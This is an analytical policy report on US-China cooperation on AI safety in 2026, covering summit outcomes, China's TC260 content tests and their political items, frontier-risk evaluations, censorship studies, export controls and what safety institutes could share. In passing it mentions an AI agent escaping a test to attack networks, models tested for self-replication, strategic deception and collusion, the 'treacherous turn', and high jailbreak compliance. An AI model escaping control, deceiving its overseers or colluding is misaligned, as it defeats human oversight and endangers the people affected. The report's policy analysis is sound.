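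Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to the White House. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as economic and trade talks at which the two teams also discussed AI. It names no technical bodies. Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing".

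He Lifeng was the counterpart Sheehan had expected. He regularly negotiates with Bessent on the economy. He was a senior official at the NDRC from 2014 to 2022 and headed it for part of that time, and one of his protégés runs it now. He could easily bring in CnAISDA's experts, since CnAISDA reportedly comes under the NDRC. The CAC sits under Cai Qi, in a different part of the system. It attended the Geneva talks, but the accounts of the New York talks do not mention it. The new channel has more senior people than the old one, but less visible expertise in testing and less visible control over releases.

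The two governments announced the results of Xi's visit on 25 and 26 September. They agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside the American one, refers throughout to "AI", so the two governments had apparently not settled the name of their dialogue.

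They also left the incident channel largely undefined. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

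Bessent gave the clearest description of the technical agenda on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". CAISI specialises in this work, and in China the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the bodies under the CAC do it. Bessent did not say which of the Chinese institutions would take part.

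Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that they still disagreed about wider rules. Bessent told an interviewer the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but an AI safety institute could not test it.

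By early December there was no public list of delegates for the November exchange. It was also unclear whether the dialogue had met separately or the governments counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. CAISI and CnAISDA may have advised their delegations in private, but there is no public evidence that either has taken part in the talks.

CAISI's absence would be partly understandable. Asia Society considers it indispensable to any serious discussion of testing but awkward as a formal counterpart, because its sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese models tie it to the rivalry between the two countries. Before the 2026 talks, CAISI's staff had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. Asia Society also suggested watching whether the Chinese delegation included Zeng Yi, the head of the Beijing institute, because his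 presence would help to show how Beijing was approaching the talks. The published accounts do not mention him.

The incident channel will need people like these even if the wider dialogue achieves little. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and began attacking foreign networks, the officials who received the warning would quickly need to know how capable the model was and how to recognise its activity. A Treasury official would have to ask CAISI or the NSA, and He Lifeng's staff would have to find the right laboratory. Naming one technical contact on each side would save time in an emergency, and the two governments could do this without agreeing on any AI rules.

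## Comparing what each side counts as harm

Two institutes that agree to work together still have to decide which of a model's answers count as failures. British and Chinese testers would both fail a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent, but they would disagree about one that argued for Taiwan's independence. China's published test rules are detailed enough to show roughly how much the two sides' standards overlap.

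### The test for Chinese AI services

China's first detailed test for public chatbots and image generators was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies that registered a service with the regulator had to assess it against these requirements and submit the results. A national standard based on them, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard (GB/T 45654) is recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the same registration process. It applies mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which helps explain its emphasis on the content models generate. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

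Both documents list the same 31 risks and set the same minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 (50 each) |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 (50 each) |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 (20 each) |
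| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invasion of privacy, defamation, harm to health | 140 (20 each) |
| Failures in high-stakes services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 (20 each) |

Three of the 31 harms are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and encouraging separatism or undermining social stability. Others become political depending on who applies them. These obviously include "false and harmful information", but also the last item in the first group, which covers anything else that Chinese law prohibits.

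A company must build three banks of questions. The main bank contains at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. The second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The third contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

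The bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, history, beliefs, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A general-purpose chatbot that avoided Chinese politics altogether would therefore fail. Developers have to teach a model which political questions to answer and how to answer them acceptably, which is harder than blocking a list of words. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. A company may not train a model on a data source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy".

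The 90% pass mark is poorly suited to the dangers that most concern the British and American institutes. A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and working instructions for a biological weapon would count as one bad answer, the same as an insulting remark about someone's occupation. If 50 questions in a 2,000-question bank cover one risk, they make up 2.5% of the bank, so a model could fail all of them and still pass. A pooled score makes sense for moderating everyday content, but not for testing an ability that could cause a disaster the first time someone used it.

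The 2024 document's advice about long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, no longer appears in the national standard's requirements or its list of risks. In a note on their translation of the Standardization Administration of China text, Georgetown University researchers said it was unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter rules were when Chinese companies were competing so hard and releasing models so quickly.

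### Public order and political security

BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, gives politics more space than TC260 does. Its "Safety and values" section has 17 categories, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reproduces with BAAI's own descriptions. Seven protect the state or its ideology:

- the national image;
- territorial unity;
- the socialist economic system;
- social stability;
- official ideology;
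- Chinese culture;
- political security.

A model loses marks for content that is "harmful to the national image" or that "maliciously slanders" the Party and its leaders. Four more categories concern morality in society, the family, personal life and work. Under family virtues, for example, a model should encourage thrift, respect for the elderly, gender equality and help between neighbours. The other six categories, which would be more familiar abroad, are cybersecurity, crime, physical and mental harm, privacy, discrimination and ethical dilemmas.

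CAICT's platform, Fangsheng, includes a safety benchmark of 400,000 Chinese-language questions on text, images and video. "Public order and morality" was one of 12 categories in its first round, alongside dangerous chemicals, gender bias and corporate confidentiality. The full benchmark also has a section called "bottom lines and red lines", which covers politically sensitive and illegal content. CAICT gives each model two scores. The responsibility score counts only accurate and appropriate answers, while the safety score also counts refusals, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect safety score.

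Fangsheng also checks whether models appeal for rights or express hostility to humans. CAICT may have added these questions out of concern about losing control of AI, but a model's remarks about humanity are weak evidence of whether it could escape from a server.

Public order is a legal concept in Europe, Japan and international law as well as in China. China's Civil Code voids contracts that offend against *gongxu liangsu* (公序良俗), public order and good customs. The principle comes from European law, and the French Civil Code of 1804 contained a version of it. Lawyers in Japan, a member of the Network, use the same four characters. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights also lets states restrict speech to protect public order, provided the restriction is necessary and set out in law. China signed that treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

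The important difference is who decides what threatens public order. In France or Japan, people can ask an independent court whether a state restriction on their speech was necessary. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1976 that free expression also protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". In China, the Communist Party treats its own rule as part of the order the law protects. Under the national security doctrine Xi Jinping announced in 2014, political security, meaning above all the Party's leadership and the socialist system, is the foundation of all other security. On this view, a chatbot that weakens trust in the Party is a security problem even if nobody gets hurt.

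TC260's political categories are older than generative AI. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the risk list in the draft generally matched China's existing rules for online content. The "socialist core values" at the top of the list are 12 ideals that the Party has promoted since 2012, including democracy, freedom, patriotism and harmony. Few people abroad would object to most of these words, but they would object to the official reading of them, under which criticism of the leadership can be a threat to harmony.

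Defenders of the Chinese approach could point out that disorder did the country great harm within living memory and that many users want protection from fraud and pornography. These concerns justify much of the list, but not the political items, because a chatbot can refuse to help a fraudster and still discuss the leadership's mistakes.

### Sorting the 31 risks

The table below sorts TC260's list by how a British or Canadian tester would probably see each item. The first row contains items for which both sides could grade most answers with the same guide. The second contains items that both would call harmful, but where they would often disagree about particular answers.

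| Likely view | Items | Number | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides would accept it | Discrimination by nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; infringement of intellectual property; leaked trade secrets; unfair competition; harm to health; misuse of a person's likeness; breaches of privacy; misuse of personal data; gross inaccuracy or useless answers in high-stakes services | 15 | 480 |
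| They would define it differently | Terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content; discrimination by ethnicity, by belief or on other grounds; breaches of business ethics; other commercial violations; damage to reputation; damage to honour; other violations of rights | 13 | 500 |
| Only China would call it harm | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system; endangering national interests or the national image; encouraging separatism or undermining social stability | 3 | 150 |

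This sorting is a judgement, and several items could be classified differently. Both sides would count "endangering national security" as a harm if it stood alone, but the list combines it with harming the country's image. Separatism is more clearly a point of difference. Pro-independence parties have governed Scotland and Quebec, so a British or Canadian institute could hardly treat an argument for independence as unsafe.

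Two testers can both check for misinformation and still disagree about which answers fail. If a user asks what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a Western tester would fail a model that left out the army's killing of civilians, while a Chinese tester might fail one that included it, under "false and harmful information" or one of the political items. Testers can also disagree about discrimination by belief. Both sides would fail an answer that insulted Muslims or Christians, but China bans the spiritual movement Falun Gong as an "evil cult", so a Chinese tester could mark down a sympathetic answer about its members. The Chinese list also has no separate item for discrimination by sexual orientation, which many Western tests include.

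On this sorting, only China would recognise a tenth of the risks and 13% of the minimum questions. However, the minimums add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions required, and the company decides what the other 870 are about. The three political items could therefore make up between 7.5% and 51% of a 2,000-question bank. A foreign partner that wants to know how political a particular test is should ask for the questions, or at least for the number of each kind.

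In a 2023 paper that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* quotes, CAICT proposed that countries explore testing methods together despite these differences, while respecting each other's "cultural diversity, political security and other demands". Two institutes could do this by sharing a marking guide for the items in the first row, marking the second row separately and publishing both sets of marks, and leaving out the third. A democratic institute could defend that arrangement at home, but would find it much harder to defend a joint report that gave a single "safety" score and marked models down for criticism of the Party.

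### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

TC260's list of 31 risks omits most of what the British and American institutes test for, but the committee's advisory documents cover much of it. One of these, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 from September 2025, covers nearly 30 risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that its passage on weapons is perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with military uses. TC260 warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data.

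The framework also has a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, with human control at the top. TC260 wants people to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official commentary that the principle should guard against runaway risks to human survival, according to China Daily. The first version already mentioned AI's use in cyberattacks. The second adds a discussion of openly released models, which TC260 says could make it easier for criminals to train malicious models.

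Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the framework's first version a declaration and the second an instruction manual, because the second contains more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. The second version still gives little guidance on testing. It sets no passing thresholds for tests of weapons knowledge or self-replication, and it does little about the dangers of open models beyond calling for stronger assessment. A shutdown button is also of limited use once a company has published a model's weights.

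The framework is not binding, but earlier guidance has led to rules. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time the second version appeared. Ten days after releasing that version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard that would grade AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

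For its July 2025 assessment, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, based on the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. A red result would have meant suspending a model's development or deployment.

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
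| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The testers could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No model red |

A British tester would recognise nearly all of these areas. They include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the four systemic risks in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. None of the seven concerns the image of China or the Party, so at least one state-backed laboratory can publish a risk assessment without political items. The results are out of date. Anthropic found strong cyber abilities in GLM-5.3 in 2026, so the green rating for cyberattacks is weak evidence about current Chinese models.

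The newest of these efforts, ForesightSafety Bench, comes from Zeng Yi's group in Beijing. The group's February 2026 paper lists 94 kinds of risk, from everyday safety failures to catastrophic and existential dangers. The group tested more than 20 leading models and reported widespread weaknesses, particularly when models acted as agents or dealt with scientific hazards. The range is impressive, but covering so many categories leaves less room for the long, expensive experiments that show whether a model could complete an attack.

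In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged Chinese work on frontier risks far less mature than American and British work, and said Chinese researchers had until recently paid little attention to strategic deception or the spread of weapons knowledge. Chinese frontier-risk tests now cover much the same subjects, but a company can pass the required content test without taking any of these tests.

### How much Chinese models censor

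Several studies have measured how the content rules affect Chinese models. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports results from four Chinese models and five from elsewhere, which were asked 145 political questions in Chinese and English, many times each. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

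The results suggest that developers deliberately trained Chinese models to avoid certain subjects, as the rules require. These models held back more than non-Chinese models even in English, and the differences between models were larger than those between languages. Training on the censored Chinese internet could still explain part of the gap.

Refusals are only the most visible form of censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared the reasoning a DeepSeek model displayed with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, an omission that a tester counting only refusals would have missed.

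CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models itself, so the extra filters on DeepSeek's own website did not affect the result. Readers cannot tell from this ratio how often any of the models repeated such narratives. The ratio also depends on which narratives CAISI, an American government agency, chose to test.

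In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Strict political training therefore did not make the model safe in the sense that most foreign institutes care about.

Political training may introduce technical flaws. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its baseline tests. The figure rose to 27% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of training the model to follow the Party's line but could not prove it. The company sells security products and tested one model, so other laboratories should try to repeat the result. If they succeed, even an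 institute with no interest in Chinese politics would have a reason to include political words in its security tests.

### Political tests in democracies

Chinese officials could fairly reply that democratic governments also examine the politics of AI models. CAISI's test of Communist Party narratives is one example. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to check Chinese models for Party talking points and censorship. It also told the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guide to managing AI risks. An executive order issued the same day limited federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out.

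European law forbids some political speech outright. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and France. In November 2025, French prosecutors widened an investigation of the social network X after its chatbot, Grok, produced a post in French denying that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for mass murder. Singapore's ministers can order corrections to statements they consider false.

Other tests check for bias or manipulation without favouring a position. Anthropic's 2025 test of even-handedness used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same help from opposing political sides. UK AISI helped run a study of how strongly AI can influence voters, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The study found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers did not mark a model down for criticising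 the government.

To judge whether a test with political content is censorship, it helps to ask whether it penalises criticism of the government behind it and whether people can challenge its rules. TC260's political items penalise such criticism, and failing can keep a service off the Chinese market. The American order applies only to federal purchases, and opponents can fight it in Congress, in court and at elections. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial limits speech more broadly than the American order but does not protect the governing party.

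The American record also has flaws by this standard. CAISI's narrative test covered a rival government's false claims but not Washington's own, and an administration that decides what counts as ideology can push companies towards its own views. A Chinese partner would have good reason to exclude that test from a joint exercise, just as an American partner would have good reason to exclude the items on China's national image.

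### The July 2026 disagreement over Chinese priorities

Observers of the World AI Conference in Shanghai disagreed about whether the Chinese government was moving beyond content security. Graylin's contacts still equated safety with controlling information, and he expected proposals about loss of control over AI to fail, although he noticed some interest in the subject at safety institutions. He argued in Graylin and colleagues that joint work against criminals and terrorists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry was more likely to succeed.

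Triolo accepted that *anquan* had usually meant public safety and social stability but believed this was "beginning to change". He pointed to Xi's opening speech at the conference, which called for AI to remain safe and controllable. A leading safety researcher there joked that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me". The Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a single process for testing a model's abilities, safety and behaviour as an agent. Triolo thought this approach treated safety as an engineering problem rather than mainly a matter of moderating content.

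Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, reached a similar view from reading Xi's speech. Xi distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones. She reads these as overlapping with what Western researchers call misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and misuse.

Graylin, Triolo and Loke disagree partly because they were describing different people. Graylin relied on people close to the regulators and on company leaders, Triolo mostly on researchers and evaluators, and Loke on a speech. Chinese scientists can take loss of control seriously while the officials who approve chatbots keep checking for banned political content. Sheehan and Singer had described much the same split in 2025. They expected content control to remain central to China's binding rules, even as TC260 and its advisers looked further ahead to large-scale risks.

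Graylin has the better evidence on the rules companies must follow. Between 2024 and 2025, the required test lost its only mention of deception, self-replication and weapons, while the new material on extreme risks went into advisory documents. Triolo and Loke are more convincing about the direction of research and official language, and the CAC's public attention to loss of control and biological risks since the conference supports their view.

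Speeches and frameworks cannot settle the question, because they require little of the government. A stronger sign would be a required test for help with weapons or for loss of control that has its own pass mark rather than counting toward the pooled 90%. The planned standard on grading AI risks could include such a test.

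## Working with bodies tied to censorship, the party or the military

Even if Chinese tests come to cover weapons and loss of control, the bodies that run them will still answer to the Communist Party, and some will have ties to censors or the armed forces. A foreign institute that wants to work with these bodies has to consider what else they could do with the material it sends, and whether refusing contact would be any safer.

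### How an exchange could do harm

Software that detects dangerous text can also detect text that censors forbid. A classifier is a program that scores text against a category, such as instructions for making a weapon, and developers usually train it on labelled examples. Training it on posts about strikes or corrupt police instead would produce a censorship tool. Methods for training a model to refuse certain requests can be adapted for censorship just as easily.

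People in China are already using language models to monitor political speech. In March 2025, TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to help a language model flag politically sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help build a tool for finding calls for protest on Western social media. There is no public case of a Chinese body reusing a foreign safety institute's classifier for censorship. That is only mildly reassuring, because the institutes have shared few such tools with China and outsiders rarely see how censors' systems work. But Chinese companies have filtered the internet for decades, so a foreign classifier would probably add little to what they can do.

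Knowing how to test a model can help someone improve it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved models' results on many tasks. Testers can use this instruction to see a model's full abilities, and developers can use it to make a better product. A scored test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to build a model with that skill measure their progress.

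China's military draws on civilian AI work. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's Llama to build a chatbot for military intelligence. Anyone could download Llama, so a ban on contact between institutes would not have stopped the researchers. The Network has also published general advice on drawing out a model's abilities. The main danger therefore comes from sharing unpublished techniques for tasks such as hacking.

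Because of China's 2017 intelligence law, a scientist at a civilian Chinese laboratory cannot credibly promise to keep a partner's test data from the Ministry of State Security. Even without that law, the Party has extensive control over staffing and research priorities at Chinese universities, according to research cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. No public evidence shows that Chinese intelligence services have obtained information through an AI safety exchange, but partners should plan for that possibility.

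Foreign guests can lend a censor legitimacy just by attending its events. In November 2014 the CAC helped run the first World Internet Conference, in the town of Wuzhen. Late on the night before it closed, the organisers slipped a draft declaration under guests' hotel doors. It called for respect for "internet sovereignty", the doctrine that each state may control the internet within its borders. Some guests objected, and the organisers dropped the text. An institute can reduce this risk by refusing to join any statement it has not approved in both languages beforehand, though it has less control over how photographs of its visit are used.

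Finally, a counterpart may be unable to speak freely. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests", which the law does not define. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Pressing a Chinese tester about a bad result in front of colleagues could get them into trouble. Sending questions in writing beforehand at least gives the tester time to seek approval.

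### What contact could provide

The most practical benefit is early warning if something goes wrong. In New York before the September 2026 summit, American and Chinese economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments then agreed to open the incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

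Past crises are a reason for doubt, because Chinese officials have sometimes not answered. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, the US ambassador struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Testers who already know each other might get through when ministers cannot, though a Chinese tester would probably still need permission to reply.

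Contact also shows how the other side tests its models and what it means by its results. In the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which began in October 2019 (Brookings, 2025), participants compared definitions for a glossary. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that this helped them see where their views of risk differed. That is a modest result for several years of meetings, but a tester who misunderstands what a Chinese colleague means by "controllable" could misread an entire report.

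Contact may also help Chinese experts who want stronger safety measures. Some of them were worried long before the current talks. A 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory and others discussed the "treacherous turn", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which an AI system obeys people only until they can no longer switch it off. Foreign ideas can therefore reach Chinese scientists through publications alone. But contact can give those scientists another reason to raise the subject with officials, as in 2024, when the prospect of an invitation to the Network gave Chinese experts an argument for creating an institute.

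Some of these experts now argue publicly for cooperation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that China and the United States had gone more than two years without official AI talks despite a growing number of incidents. Foreigners should be careful about how they support such experts, because officials may distrust a scientist who seems to be repeating American demands.

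Cooperation could also provide a first way to check claims. Bucknall and colleagues discuss methods for confirming how much computing power someone used to train a model, or whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Most are at an early stage. A simpler check is to repeat a Chinese laboratory's tests of models with public weights. Matching scores would be some evidence that the laboratory reports its tests honestly. Building confidence in its results for unreleased models would take many such checks, and even then the laboratory could misreport the most sensitive case.

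### The argument that Beijing gives up little

Critics of engagement reply that Beijing gives up very little in these openings and Washington could lose a good deal. As Graylin, writing with colleagues, sets out the critics' case, removing Chinese companies from American trade blacklists would transfer real capability in return for goodwill. Joint safety work could lend legitimacy to China's content rules, and new international bodies could spread Chinese standards.

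Graylin agrees with the critics about Beijing's motives but thinks they are wrong about the consequences. He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side something new to check. On that basis, he favours a shared vocabulary for incidents, a set of tests that both countries recognise, and a trial removal of a few companies from the blacklist, none of which he thinks requires trust.

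Graylin's test, which compares each step with having no contact, is sensible because an offer that requires little of Beijing can still be useful. Refusing to talk would leave China's censors and military with everything they have now, while foreign testers would learn less. But the comparison has to include the risks of each step. Agreeing on a shared vocabulary carries almost no risk. Graylin calls taking companies off the blacklist reversible, but Washington could not recover the chips or software a company had bought before being put back on the list. An institute can accept his argument about vocabulary and tests without taking a position on the blacklist.

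### What the law allows

The main American restriction is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send these organisations specified American goods, software or technology. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

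BAAI has been on the US Entity List since 25 March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says BAAI was added because it acquired, or tried to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation, and developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The rule requires a licence to supply BAAI with anything that US export regulations cover, and officials refuse applications by default. The rule also covers some products made abroad with American technology. A British or Singaporean institute that sends BAAI American software could therefore break it too.

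BAAI called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and said it was shocked, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reports that it also argued that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. Both points are true of much of its work, but neither rebuts the charge about defence projects. The word "private" is misleading, since *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that the Beijing city government and China's science ministry fund the academy. The American notice names no project or customer, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

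The listing still allows conversation, because US export rules generally do not cover published information or the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. A separate provision lets people working on a standard release some less sensitive technology, even to listed bodies, if they intend to publish the standard. An American tester can therefore attend a conference with BAAI's staff or discuss a published benchmark with them. Before sending them unpublished test software or privately helping them fix a model, the tester would need legal advice and perhaps a licence, which officials would probably refuse.

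A January 2025 rule also added the Chinese developer Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). CAISI could still download and test Z.ai's public models, because downloading a model sends nothing to the company. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A joint project with any of these companies could become unlawful partway through.

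In September 2025 the US government extended its export controls to companies in which listed organisations own at least half, but then suspended the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, a partner will have to check who owns a Chinese laboratory as well as whether the laboratory is on the list.

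The other rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. An institute planning a joint test in which a Chinese company logs in remotely to the institute's computers should check whether the rule applies. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, which has led much of the Network's testing.

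In October, Washington also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. CAISI is part of a civilian department, so it would presumably need an exemption to keep testing Chinese models. China's commerce ministry condemned the order but in the same statement urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing evidently did not want the dispute to end the talks.

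### What an institute can share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal on sharing. It advises the British and American institutes on what to give the rest of the Network, so its intended recipients are friendlier than a Chinese state laboratory. Thurnherr asks whether each kind of information could include sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase security risks. If the answer to both is no, Thurnherr recommends sharing the information by default. If either answer is yes, the institutes should keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a single trusted ally. They should decide less clear cases individually.

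She also points out that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that handles their secrets carelessly. The risk is greater in an exchange with China. An American developer that suspected its evaluator of discussing its models in Shanghai could withdraw access, and the institute would lose more knowledge than it gained from the exchange.

The last column of the table adapts her advice to a Chinese body with ties to the state. Its entries are judgements about sensible defaults, and a particular request could justify an exception.

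| Material | Thurnherr's advice for the Network | Default for a Chinese state-linked body |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of AI incidents | Share | Share and publish |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Share | Share and publish |
| Evaluation software | Share | Share only what is already open source |
| Lessons on running an institute | Share | Share general lessons, but no security arrangements |
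| Results for released models | Case by case | Share once they are public |
| Forecasts and risk estimates | Case by case | Share general forecasts, but no detailed routes to misuse |
| Detailed evaluation methods | Case by case | Share methods for harmless tasks only |
| Results for unreleased models, or access to them | Withhold | Withhold |
| Cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold | Give a bare warning if others are in danger |
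| Weights, training data and other company secrets | Withhold | Withhold |

Bucknall and colleagues use a different method and reach similar conclusions. They consider four risks: that cooperation could advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Of the four areas of work they assess, they judge that verification research and writing shared protocols carry less risk than building common infrastructure or developing evaluations. The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because Thurnherr also co-wrote the second paper, which has 22 authors.

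Thurnherr would share infrastructure by default. Bucknall and colleagues seem to disagree, but mostly because they use the term more broadly. Thurnherr means software such as Britain's Inspect, while Bucknall and colleagues also include shared computing clusters, which a partner could use to train a dangerous model. They agree that Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot probably expose no sensitive information. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used Inspect, so withholding it now would achieve little.

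Neither proposal treats censorship as a separate risk. Both were designed mainly to protect national security and company secrets, but material that threatens neither can still help a government silence people. An institute dealing with a body tied to censorship therefore also needs to ask whether the recipient could use the material to find or suppress lawful speech. The next two cases show when the answer changes the decision.

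### First case: defining a reportable incident

Suppose experts from TC260 ask UK AISI to help define which AI incidents countries should report to each other. The request would be timely, because the American and Chinese governments have set up a channel without publishing a definition. Thurnherr puts incident definitions in her safest category. A definition contains no company secrets, and a leak would do no harm because the partners would publish it anyway. Bucknall and colleagues also consider it a suitable subject. They add that the partners must agree on how large an incident has to be, what information they will share, and with whom.

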